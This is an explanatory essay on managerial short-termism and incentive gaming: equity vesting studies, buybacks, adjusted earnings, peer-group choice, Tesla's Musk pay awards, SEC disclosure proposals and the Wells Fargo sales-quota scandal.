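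In general, one more dollar of borrowing adds a dollar to this year's earnings and α/r to the market value. Here r is the discount rate and α is the weight investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. The manager collects the rise in market value only on π, the fraction of shares about to be sold, and bears next year's cost only on the rest. The manager therefore borrows until the cost of one more dollar, c′(b), reaches:

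c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

The owners would want the manager to stop when c′(b) reaches 1 + r. c′(b) − 1 is the minimum return the manager requires from an investment that lowers current earnings. The table uses a discount rate r of 10%, so any investment returning more than 10% would benefit the owners.

| Weight on current earnings (α) | Manager sells no shares | Manager sells 5% | Manager sells 10% |
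|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 83% |

The problem gets worse as managers care more about the current share price, contrary to Jensen's argument. It also depends on what investors can see. Cutting a new factory would deceive nobody because factories are easy to identify in the accounts, but spending on extra attention to clients looks like any other running cost.

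This makes the theory hard to test with accounting data. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which Jensen took as a sign that managers had no reason to hold back on investing. Stein replies that if managers approve only projects with very high returns, investors should welcome the few they announce.

Stein also describes the suggestive case of Analog Devices, a chipmaker that financed small technology firms through a subsidiary. The firms' losses did not count against the company's profits until an accounting change in 1985. Its investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing.

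### Investment in quarters when shares vest

Managers choose when to sell their shares, so a direct comparison of those who are about to sell with those who are not can't establish whether a planned sale causes short-term decisions. A chief executive who learns that demand is shrinking might sell shares and cut research for that reason, without either decision causing the other.

Vesting schedules help with this problem. Shares that vest in March 2009 may come from a grant in March 2006, when the board could hardly have known whether early 2009 would be a good time to cut research. Chief executives often sell when shares vest, to spread their risk or pay the tax. If investment falls in the quarters when shares vest, the approaching sale is a more likely cause than a change in business conditions.

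Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, applied this idea to 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. An average of $785,000 in shares and options vested each quarter, though nothing vested in 62% of quarters. They compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its share price, cash, debts and other conditions.

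When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Chief executives also sold $140,000 more stock in the same quarter.

The vesting dates were not random, so the result could have other explanations. Some grants vest only when the company meets a profit target, and cutting research could help it do so. The result held when Edmans, Fang and Lewellen excluded those grants. Boards might also schedule vesting for periods when they expect fewer good projects, but the result held for grants made at least two years before vesting, when such periods would have been hard to predict.

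It is harder to show that the cuts were harmful, because a chief executive who normally spends too much might become more careful before selling shares. Other costs should probably have fallen too in that case, but neither the cost of goods nor other operating expenses changed relative to sales. The cuts were also larger where big investors owned less of the company. Big investors have more reason to look beyond the latest earnings, so a cut would be less likely to impress them.

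Investment partly recovered over the next three quarters. This fits the idea that managers had put off worthwhile projects, since they would have had little reason to restart wasteful ones. Much of the damage may therefore have come from delay, which usually costs a firm less than abandoning a project.

Cutting spending to raise earnings helps an executive who is selling stock only if investors hear about the higher earnings before the sale. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more equity vested, and their share prices rose by about 2.5% when they issued it. Chief executives sold an average of $958,414 of stock in the 20 trading days after such guidance, so the rise was worth about $24,000 to each of them on average.

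These results come from a period when vesting options were worth about three times as much as vesting stock. Performance shares now make up most long-term awards, and the number that vest depends on recent results. A chief executive therefore has two reasons to raise earnings before vesting, which would make it harder for researchers to separate the effect of the vesting date from the effect of the results.

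### News, buybacks and acquisitions

Managers can also time good news without changing the business. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, examined 337,547 company news items. They separated discretionary news, such as product announcements and conferences, from news with a fixed timetable, such as annual meetings. In months when vesting schedules predicted that the chief executive would sell shares, companies released 0.57 more discretionary items, an increase of 20%. The additional news was positive, and scheduled news did not increase similarly.

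Companies released less discretionary news in the months just before and after vesting, which suggests that managers moved announcements into the vesting month rather than finding more to announce. Each news item in a vesting month raised the share price by about 0.40% over 16 days, but only 0.25% over 31 days. When news came out within 30 days of a vesting date, the chief executive's next share sale typically came five days later.

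Goncalves-Pinto and co-authors don't regard this as a major conflict between managers and shareholders. They estimate that the average chief executive gained $21,040 a year. People who traded or made other decisions before the delayed news came out are the most likely to lose.

Share buybacks and acquisitions can do more damage. In a buyback, a company uses its own money to buy its shares. If those shares later do worse than the market, the shareholders who did not sell have paid too much, whatever the reason. Later returns are therefore a better guide to the value of a buyback than to that of a research cut.

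*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) covers both kinds of deal between 2006 and 2015, with about 280,000 monthly observations for each. The table shows what happened when one standard deviation more equity vested.

| Outcome | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chance in a given month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Increase in that chance | 1.2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
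| Return relative to the market in the first year afterwards | 0.44% lower | 0.25% lower |
| Return relative to the market in the second year afterwards | 0.44% lower | 0.24% lower |

The extra buybacks were worth about $6 million a year at an average-sized company. When vesting was in the highest fifth, shares did 1.0 to 1.6% worse than those of similar companies in the second year after a buyback. Chief executives also sold more than twice as much of their own stock in the two days after a buyback announcement as in the two days before. This is hard to reconcile with the usual justification for buybacks, that the shares are cheap.

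The study measures vesting equity in dollars, so a high share price raises the amount. An overpriced company might then have both a large amount vesting and poor later returns, even if the vesting had no effect on the decision. Edmans, Fang and Huang partly address this possibility by comparing companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, and they still find the pattern for buybacks.

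The evidence on acquisitions is weaker. All 12 estimates of later returns were negative, but only five were statistically significant. Larger vesting amounts also preceded larger write-downs, which companies record when a business they bought is worth less than they thought. The increase over four years was 0.38% of the amount spent on deals, while write-downs averaged about 15%.

An extreme example is the software company Bazaarvoice, which bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Executives had written internally that the deal would leave them with no real competitors. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The Department of Justice sued in January 2013 to undo the merger, and the price fell below $7. Insiders can therefore profit before a problem emerges, but the sales do not prove that they bought PowerReviews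 to sell their shares.

The typical gain was far smaller. Edmans, Fang and Huang estimate that the rise in share price on the announcement added $58,250 to the value of a year's vesting equity for a buyback and $28,562 for an acquisition. They argue that sums of this size could still lead a well-paid chief executive to make a bad acquisition, because people have broken the law for similar amounts. The median gain from illegal insider trading in the 1980s was $17,628 per security, or $36,830 in 2011 dollars. Vesting could also be the deciding factor when a manager already favours a deal for other reasons.

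### When options vested early

Another test came from FAS 123-R, a 2004 accounting standard that made companies record options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by making them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), studied 723 companies that did so. At these companies, chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

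The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year began in July had to comply in July 2005, while one whose year began in May had until May 2006. Companies with the earlier deadlines mostly sped up vesting in 2005 and those with later deadlines in 2006, although the companies were otherwise very similar. If early vesting caused investment cuts, the cuts should have followed the same timetable.

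Companies cut both research and capital spending in the year when options vested early. For each standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early, the Frankfurt School, where Sautner was a professor, puts the fall at 41% of the earlier average investment rate, or about $14 million at the median company in the group. Over the next year, chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

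The estimate is much larger than the $1.8 million above, but the events were different. Early vesting removed years of waiting at once, while ordinary vesting releases one instalment and leaves the manager with other unvested shares. The effect has the same direction in both designs, which is more convincing because the designs have different weaknesses.

### Does the whole economy underinvest?

When managers postpone some projects before selling shares, the economy as a whole does not necessarily invest too little. The vesting studies compare periods of high and low vesting, so they cannot show how much companies would invest if nobody cared about the current share price. A competitor may also take on a project that one company gives up.

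*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) estimated the effect of short-termism on the wider economy by studying pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, which can exist without any vesting date. Companies that just met a forecast had slower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards than companies that just missed. Equitable Growth reported figures from an earlier draft, in which research spending grew 2.5% more slowly at companies that just met a forecast. Missing a forecast cost a chief executive about 7% of total pay.

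Terry built a model of the economy to match such patterns. In the model, pressure to meet forecasts slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and makes people about 1% worse off. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would be about 2.4% smaller after 50 years. Terry's 2017 draft put the lost growth at 0.1% a year, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

The same pressure raises the value of the companies in the model by about 1%, because it restrains managers whose interests differ from the owners'. The wider economy loses because research also benefits other companies and customers, who have no say in how much of it a company does. So shareholders could be right to maintain the pressure even if the country would be better off without it.

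Companies might sacrifice future customers as well as research. In *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) found that markups, the gap between prices and costs, grew 0.8% more at companies that just met forecasts than at those that just missed. This resembles Stein's example of a company that overcharges now and loses customers later.

Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented*, doubts that short-termism is a large economic problem. Critics have complained about it for decades. In the early 1980s, as Chicago Booth recounts, Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard accused American companies of neglecting the long term. Kaplan argues that if the critics had been right, profits should be lower by now, and venture capital and private equity investors should have earned unusually high returns by financing the projects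 that listed companies had neglected. Kaplan finds little sign of either.

The law professor Mark Roe made a similar case in 2022, citing steady research spending and the high prices investors pay for companies that have yet to make a profit. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* gives evidence on both sides. Research spending and share prices relative to earnings have reached historic highs, but surveys find that companies demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justifies.

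High valuations of unprofitable companies are limited evidence that investors are patient in general. In Stein's model, managers have the least reason to inflate earnings when current earnings are a poor predictor of future earnings, as at a young biotechnology company. Investors could be patient with such a company and still press an established manufacturer for short-term earnings.

Rising research spending likewise does not show how much companies would have spent without the pressure. But the long record of high profits is hard to reconcile with the claim that American companies have been sacrificing their future on a large scale since the 1980s. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be almost invisible in such figures, so Kaplan's evidence and Terry's estimate can both be right.

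In September 2025 President Trump called for American companies to report results every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supported the idea. Managers would have fewer reporting deadlines, but each report might affect the share price more, because six months of earnings contain proportionately less noise than three. The change would leave vesting dates in place, so a chief executive with shares vesting in March could still announce good news or a buyback that month.

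## Who defines the measure and sets the target

Managers can earn a bonus without improving the result if the board changes the rule. The invented bonus plan pays nothing for earnings below $4.50 a share. Suppose the chief executive is heading for $4.20. Under the existing rule, the chief executive could cut research to reach $4.50. The chief executive could instead persuade the board to redefine earnings, give more weight to another measure, choose different companies for comparison or lower the threshold.

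Changing a pay rule does not directly harm the business, but managers who expect the board to protect their pay in a bad year have less reason to avoid one. Boards also change rules for good reasons, such as removing the effect of luck on pay or keeping a manager whom a rival wants to hire. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell gaming from sensible judgement.

### Earnings that leave out costs

American companies must report profit under official accounting rules (GAAP). About two thirds of S&P 500 companies also announce adjusted earnings, which leave out items that management considers unrepresentative, and many use the adjusted figure to set pay. If the board agrees to ignore 60 cents a share spent on closing a factory, earnings of $4.20 become $4.80 and the bonus rises from zero to $1.6 million.

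Closing a factory may be the right decision, and a manager who would lose a bonus over it might keep an unprofitable factory open. But for a company that closes something every year, closures are a regular cost, and adjusted earnings that exclude them overstate its profit.

*Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (Guest, Kothari and Pozen, 2023) found that some S&P 500 companies with adjusted earnings far above their official earnings overpaid their chief executives. The estimated excess was 5 to 20% of total pay, or about $600,000 to $2.4 million. These companies also had worse official earnings and share returns than others, so the extra pay is hard to explain as a reward for success. Companies with small or negative adjustments did not seem to overpay, and Guest and colleagues think most chief executives' pay rewards skill and performance.

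The excess was largest where the chief executive had less influence. A powerful chief executive may be able to get high pay openly, while a weaker one needs a justification that investors will accept. Guest and colleagues could not tell whether boards helped mislead investors or whether management had fooled the boards too.

### Choosing the weights afterwards

Suppose a bonus is the average of two amounts, one based on profit and the other on shareholder return. Each amount is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million, independently of the other, so the expected bonus is $2 million. If the board always puts all the weight on the measure that turned out better, the expected bonus rises to $2.5 million, because the manager receives $1 million only when both measures do badly.

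In *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, Morse, Nanda and Seru (2010) looked for this pattern in American companies from 1992 to 2003. They concluded that powerful chief executives got their boards to give more weight to whichever measure had turned out better, and that this explained 10 to 30% of the link between incentive pay and performance. Companies where this happened went on to perform worse and lose value.

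In *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, Wan objects that almost all companies change the weights afterwards, not just those with powerful chief executives. A board might do so in the owners' interest, for example after learning that one measure poorly reflects the manager's work. In their reply, *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, Morse, Nanda and Seru argue that sensible changes would not explain the loss of value. But a board worried about losing its chief executive in a difficult period could also choose the more generous measure, so the loss might have another cause.

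### Choosing the comparison companies

Boards look at pay at other companies when they decide how much to pay their own executives. Richard Grasso, who ran the New York Stock Exchange until 2003, received a $187 million package. The exchange had compared his pay with pay at banks and insurers, many of them far larger, but not with pay at any other stock exchange. The choice had some logic, because his predecessor had gone on to run the insurer Aetna and his successor came from Citicorp.

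In *Inside the black box*, Faulkender and Yang (2010) studied the comparison lists of 657 large and medium-sized companies in the first year that the SEC required companies to publish them. They matched each company on a list with one that looked equally suitable but was not on it, based on industry, size and other features, including whether top executives had moved between the firms. At the median company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives $470,480 (10.7%) more than the matched companies did.

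A chief executive's pay was 0.58% higher for each 1% increase in the peer group's median pay. If the link is causal, having peers who earn 10.7% more would raise a chief executive's pay by about 6%, or roughly $380,000 for the median chief executive in the study.

The chosen companies might have harder jobs to fill in ways the matching missed. But the pay gap was larger in short lists, where a few highly paid peers can move the median, and at companies whose directors sat on many other boards. *Peer Group Choice and Chief Executive Officer Compensation* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a study that tried to distinguish boards' motives for choosing highly paid peers. In about a third of cases, the choice was associated with worse later operating performance, less talented chief executives and weaker oversight. In the rest, boards seemed to be trying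 to attract and keep good executives.

Boards also judge performance against peer companies, usually by comparing shareholder returns. Managers would prefer weak peers, but there is less evidence of gaming here. In *The Choice of Peers for Relative Performance Evaluation in Executive Compensation*, Bizjak, Kalpathy and colleagues (2022) found that the peers companies chose removed the effects of shared luck better than four plausible alternatives. Companies that used a market index could have saved about $118,000 per award by choosing their product-market rivals instead. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021) also found that most companies' choices of peers sensibly reduced risk, though some weaker choices seemed to serve the executives.

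### Lowering the goal in a bad year

The pandemic gave boards a reason to change goals in the middle of 2020. *Sharing the Pain* (2020), a Stanford study published by the Forum, found that 502 companies in the Russell 3000 index changed the pay of chief executives or directors in the first half of the year. Many of the changes were pay cuts. According to Mondaq, 92 companies changed their bonuses, 31 of them in the chief executive's favour. The pay consultancy Meridian (2021) surveyed nearly 300 companies and found that 25% changed their bonus plans over the whole year.

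Boards could justify adjusting bonuses during the pandemic because executives had not caused it, and managers with no chance of a bonus might leave or stop trying. Most boards that adjusted bonuses still paid less than the target amount, according to the Forum's *How the COVID-19 Pandemic Influenced Incentive Plans* (2021). Some went further, such as Nike's, which paid top executives between $2.2 million and $6.8 million each to make up for the pandemic's effect on their incentive pay (the Forum's *Incentive Design Changes in Response to Covid-19*, 2020).

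Removing bad luck from pay is fair to shareholders only if the board removes good luck too. In the invented plan, suppose luck alone is equally likely to lower earnings from $5.00 a share to $4.00 or raise them to $6.00, and the board can respond by moving every goal by $1.00.

| Earnings per share | Goals stay fixed | Board lowers goals after bad luck only | Board adjusts for all luck |
|---|---|---|---|
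| $4.00 | nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
| $6.00 | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Average bonus | $2 million | $3 million | $2 million |

According to the law firm Cooley (2020), the Stanford researchers asked whether such one-sided adjustments let chief executives gain from any outside shock. We cannot tell from 2020 data, because the answer depends on whether the same boards raise their goals after a windfall. After the windfall of 2001, Fannie Mae's directors gave executives an extra award instead of raising the goals.

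### Tesla's 2018 award

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Elon Musk options in 12 instalments, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Each instalment required a higher market value and an operational milestone. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla had met all these conditions by early 2023. In *2018 CEO Performance Award*, Tesla credits the plan with a shareholder return of about 1,100% and with turning a $2.2 billion loss into a $15.0 billion profit.

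A Tesla shareholder sued over how the board had set the terms of Elon Musk's pay award, initially valued at about $56 billion. In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had controlled the decision and had failed to prove that the award was fair to Tesla. It ordered the company to cancel the options. Shareholders then approved the award a second time, but the court refused to change its ruling, partly because Tesla had given them misleading information, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

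On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (O'Connell 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*) and did not decide whether the terms were fair, but they agreed that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy. The court awarded the shareholder $1 in damages. Musk keeps options that the law firm Katten, in *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, valued at more than $100 billion at the time of the ruling.

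### Tesla's 2025 award

In November 2025, holders of over 75% of the shares voted backed a second award, according to Meridian (2025). The award offers Musk up to 423.7 million shares in 12 equal tranches over ten years. He must give up $334.09, the share price on the grant date, for each share that vests, so the award works much like an option.

The terms are in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The first tranche requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of 12 operational milestones, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12. When the board granted the award in September 2025, Tesla was worth about $1 trillion. Eight of the milestones are profit levels, and the other four concern products. Several could be met without the result that shareholders presumably want:

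- **20 million vehicles delivered.** The count starts with the first car Tesla ever delivered, and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, put the total so far at just over 8 million. The company therefore needs fewer than 1.2 million a year for ten years, about a third below its 2023 production of 1.85 million. A car also counts as delivered when Tesla puts it into service as its own robotaxi, so it does not need a buyer.
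- **10 million active FSD subscriptions.** FSD is Tesla's driving software. Tesla needs an average of 10 million paid subscriptions over three months, with no minimum price. At $100 a month they would bring in $1 billion a month, and at $1 they would bring in $10 million, but both would meet the milestone. Once Tesla has met it, later cancellations do not matter. The software need not drive without supervision either, because the definition includes systems that are "autonomous or similar" under specified conditions.
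- **1 million bots delivered.** A bot is any robot or other mobile product that uses artificial intelligence, apart from vehicles. The definition sets no minimum size, price or usefulness, so a million small toys would seem to qualify.

The profit milestones in Musk's Tesla award use adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, the wear and ageing of equipment, and the cost of paying staff in shares. Suppose Tesla spends $100 billion on machines that last five years and bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. The machines lose $20 billion of value a year, so Tesla loses $5 billion a year on them, but its annual adjusted EBITDA is $15 billion higher. Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out the cost of Musk's own award.

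The market-value condition offers some protection, since investors are unlikely to double Tesla's value because it sells cheap toys. Tesla's average value must also meet the goal over both 30 days and six months, so a brief jump in the share price helps less. But market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so Tesla could raise it by selling new shares without making existing ones worth more. If Tesla makes an acquisition for more than $20 billion, the remaining market-value goals rise by the purchase price.

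The award also relaxes its requirements if regulation, war, a pandemic or another outside event seriously hinders the robot, robotaxi or software goals. In that case, Musk can earn tranches from September 2028 based on market value, without meeting the usual number of operational milestones. This protects Musk from bad luck, but no similar provision raises the goals if a change in regulation helps Tesla.

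Tesla's disinterested directors have the final say on what counts, and must decide in good faith and in line with the award's aims, so they could refuse to count the toys. This protection depends on the directors' independence, which was a central issue in the Delaware case. Another lawsuit like that one would be harder to bring, because Tesla is now a Texas company and its bylaws require shareholders to own 3% of it before they can sue on its behalf. If Tesla is valued at $1 trillion, that stake is worth about $30 billion.

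Tesla valued Musk's award at $87.8 billion, according to Verdict, though it could be worth about $1 trillion if the company meets every goal. Musk can earn shares before March 2033, but none vest until then unless he dies, becomes disabled or loses his job without cause, or control of Tesla changes.

### Disclosure as a check

Investors can object to a convenient measure or peer group only if they know about it. In 2006 the SEC began requiring companies to name the peers they used to set pay. Because most companies had chosen that year's peers before the SEC issued the rule, Faulkender and Yang (2012) could compare the peers chosen before and after it in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*

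The preference for highly paid peers persisted over the next three years and grew at companies with weaker oversight. Companies added higher-paid peers and dropped lower-paid ones. Boards may have copied other companies, or executives may have used the published figures to ask for more pay. The rule applied to every company at once, so other changes during those years, including the financial crisis, could also have contributed.

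Since 2023 most companies have also had to publish a pay-versus-performance table. It sets several years of executive pay beside shareholder return, the return of a peer group, net income and the measure the company considers most important. The pay figures include "compensation actually paid", which revalues shares and options each year. If a chief executive receives 20,000 restricted shares at $50 and the price ends the year at $75, the table reports $1.5 million for them, even though none have vested.

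The SEC proposed two sets of changes in 2026. On 19 May it proposed reducing pay disclosure and ending mandatory shareholder votes on pay for about 81% of companies. On 13 November it proposed simplifying the rules for the rest, as SEC (2026) sets out:

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Executives whose pay companies must report | Usually five or more | Usually two, the chief executive and finance chief |
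| Main pay tables | Four | Three, covering pay earned, pay granted and the status of share awards |
| Perks that companies need not report | Below $10,000 in total | Below $150,000 in total |
| Pay figure in the pay-versus-performance table | Compensation actually paid | Total pay earned |

The SEC argues that the current rules cost companies more than the information is worth to investors, and that the new tables would make it easier to follow an award from grant to payout. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants to make it easier for companies to go public and stay public. The peer-group evidence gives the SEC some support, since more disclosure did not stop that practice.

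The case against the changes is that investors would lose information they need to spot gaming. Morse and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about their pay contracts in advance, because rigged weights are hard to detect afterwards. Under the new threshold, a company could give its chief executive $140,000 of personal flights a year without reporting them. Pay earned is easier to understand than compensation actually paid, but it may be a poor guide to this year's performance. Shares that vest this year may come from a grant made several years ago.

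The SEC would also delete a list of 15 example topics that companies use when they explain their pay decisions. That list includes the instruction to name comparison companies. If companies stopped naming them, shareholders could no longer check whether a board had picked highly paid peers.

Neither proposal has taken effect. In *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), the SEC allows 60 days for comments after official publication, so the comment period on the November changes will end no earlier than January 2027.

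## The Wells Fargo sales quotas

Executives set performance measures for the people below them as well as for themselves. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, they gave branch employees sales quotas. The employees met these quotas partly by opening accounts that customers did not need or had never asked for.

The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling carried out 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Critics doubted that directors could investigate a failure that occurred under their own oversight. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called the investigation only nominally independent and noted that Institutional Shareholder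 Services had recommended voting against all four directors. The report's account of the quotas is easier to trust than its account of the board, because Wells Fargo later admitted much the same facts about the quotas to federal prosecutors.

### Eight products per household

Wells Fargo's favourite measure was the cross-sell ratio, the number of accounts and other products per customer household. A household with a checking account, a savings account, a debit card and a credit card counted as having four products. Executives treated a high ratio as a sign of strong customer relationships, since people who trust a bank tend to bring it more of their business.

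Wells Fargo aimed to sell each customer eight products. Richard Kovacevich had started a programme called GR-8 at the bank Norwest, and he brought its focus on cross-selling to Wells Fargo when the two banks merged in 1998. John Stumpf, chief executive from 2007, was just as committed to cross-selling.

In line with Goodhart's law, the ratio became a less reliable sign of strong customer relationships once employees had to raise it. Managers can easily mistake such a measure for the goal itself, and researchers have also produced this error in experiments.

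The bank published the ratio every quarter and called cross-selling the cornerstone of its business. According to the SEC, it told investors that the ratio covered products customers "used", although it included accounts that customers never used and the bank later closed. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* records that by about 2010, many people in the branch division thought its sales plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked why its head, Carrie Tolstedt, was preparing a plan they knew was unattainable. A colleague replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

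### From yearly goals to daily quotas

Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set sales goals each year. Staff called these goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to reach them. The division passed the goals down to regions, districts and branches, and then to individual bankers as a number of products to sell each day.

Managers could check anyone's progress on a scorecard updated daily. Daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked regions and districts. Some managers called their branches several times a day. In January the daily targets rose for a campaign called Jump into January, and bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects. Some bankers delayed opening accounts that customers had requested in December so that the accounts would count in January, much as executives save earnings for a year when those earnings will raise their bonus.

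Bankers had to pass minimum levels of sales and other results to earn any bonus. Wells Fargo's directors report these payments for daily sales in the first quarter of 2012. The last column assumes 60 working days.

| Qualifying sales per day | Bonus for the quarter | Bonus per sale |
|---|---|---|
| about 9 | $250 | $0.46 |
| about 11 | $500 | $0.76 |
| 13 | $800 | $1.03 |

Bankers could also earn bonuses for profit and customer service. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and generally 20 to 25% for more senior regional managers.

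After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales goals, and witnesses said that managers often promoted the best sellers. Some employees lost their jobs or moved to other roles after missing their goals, though investigators could not establish how many. Between 2011 and 2015, staff turnover in the division was at least 30% a year, and it reached 41% in the year to October 2012. Many branches therefore relied on inexperienced bankers working under managers who had been promoted for their sales.

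The goals also ratcheted upward. Suppose a branch sells 100 products in a year, 20 of which customers do not need, and the bank then asks for 10% more. If customers still need only 80, the branch has to sell 30 unnecessary products to reach 110. Regional managers made this argument to their superiors, who mostly took it as an attempt to negotiate easier goals.

### What staff did to meet the quotas

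Much of the gaming did not involve forgery. Bankers persuaded customers to open second and third checking accounts, or told them that a product came only as part of a package. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. According to many witnesses, Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

Other employees opened accounts without customers' permission. They forged signatures, ordered credit cards in customers' names, and created PINs for debit cards that customers did not know they had. They needed the PINs because staff also received credit for enrolling customers in online banking, which required an activated card.

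The bank tried to discourage worthless accounts by checking whether customers put money into them. Some employees responded with "simulated funding", moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one, or briefly depositing their own, so that the new account appeared to be in use. One employee admitted doing this because a new account needed $100 before the banker received credit.

Minimum quality standards could also become targets. In Arizona, the regional head told a district manager to keep the share of branches' accounts with a deposit above the required 87.5%, but warned that aiming for 100% would reduce sales.

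### The share of accounts with a deposit

Wells Fargo's records suggest how the quality of new accounts changed as the quotas rose. The bank's funding rate was the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose to more than 95% by 2016. From 2008 on, the rate was lower in January, when the bank ran its sales campaign, than in the average month.

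Wells Fargo recorded 288 allegations of sales misconduct against employees in the second quarter of 2007, 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 and 958 in the first quarter of 2016. Workforce growth explains only part of the increase between 2007 and 2013, because allegations per employee nearly tripled.

An empty account does not prove misconduct, since some customers change their minds. But the increase each January fits the sales campaign better, because there is no obvious reason why customers would have changed their minds more often in that month.

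The recovery after 2012 is harder to interpret. Wells Fargo began lowering its goals in 2013 and watched employees more closely, and either change could have improved the accounts. By the end of that year it had also made the funding rate part of bankers' bonus plans, which gave them another reason to fake deposits. But fake deposits probably do not explain the recovery, because the number of suspected cases fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, when the review of them ended.

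The gaming had little effect on the published ratio. The directors' consultants recalculated it without any account that lacked a real deposit, any suspected case of simulated funding or any suspect credit card opened between May 2011 and July 2015. This lowered the ratio, which was about 6.16 at the end of 2013, by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. The Department of Justice nevertheless describes the effect of unused and unauthorised products as substantial. Both statements could be true, because the department's description covers more products, including authorised ones that customers never used.

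The effect was also small because the quotas counted new sales, while the ratio counted products that were still open. The bank generally closed accounts without deposits after 60 to 90 days, which removed them from the ratio, and bankers then had to find new sales to meet the next quota. Staff could therefore open huge numbers of worthless accounts without bringing the bank much closer to eight products per household.

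### Pressure mattered more than bonuses

Wells Fargo's directors concluded that bankers cheated mainly because of pressure to meet sales goals, though they thought the bonus plan had made matters worse by giving sales too much weight. Shearman & Sterling tested whether bonuses were the motive by reading the bank's files on 1,341 investigations that ended in dismissal or resignation. Employees often blamed the pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses.

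The lawyers did not choose the files at random, and they looked at a disproportionate number of managers. People facing dismissal might also rather blame their boss than admit to greed. But in 2004 the bank's investigators had similarly found that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, filed a *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* containing letters in which employees describe the same fear. One complained in 2012 that executives had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. A senior executive who read 19 internal complaints in 2016, though, judged that at least half involved both pressure and greed.

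The size of the payments makes the directors' conclusion plausible. Suppose a banker earns $35,000 a year and would need six months to find another job. If missing a goal raises the banker's chance of losing the current job by 10 percentage points, it costs an average of $1,750 in lost salary, seven times the smallest quarterly bonus in the table.

The slope b in the earlier model included only extra pay. At Wells Fargo, it would also have to include the chance of keeping a job, winning a promotion or avoiding a humiliating phone call. A board that looked only at the bonus formula would have thought the incentive was weak. Wells Fargo's auditors made a similar mistake in 2012, when they concluded that the bonus plans adequately balanced sales with customer service and sales quality. They relied mainly on the plan documents and didn't interview any bankers.

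Cutting bonuses alone would therefore have left much of the problem in place. But pay may have mattered more to the people who set the quotas. The bank admitted that growth in the cross-sell ratio affected the pay of some executives, including Tolstedt.

### A few bad employees

In 2004 Tolstedt warned Stumpf in an email that a bank was "asking for trouble" if it paid bankers for daily sales alone. That August, an internal investigator reported that cases of gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that two other banks had cut dismissals sharply by revising their sales incentives. The report went to several senior managers, but the directors found no sign that it reached Tolstedt or the board.

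The bank instead relied on training and dismissals. It fired about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for this reason, he took it as good news, because it meant 99% were behaving properly. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic". Years later, he agreed in testimony to the OCC that the problem had been systemic.

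The 1% included only employees the bank had caught. It was also a yearly figure, so the share who broke the rules at some point was higher. If many people in different branches cheat in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the rules they work under than their individual characters.

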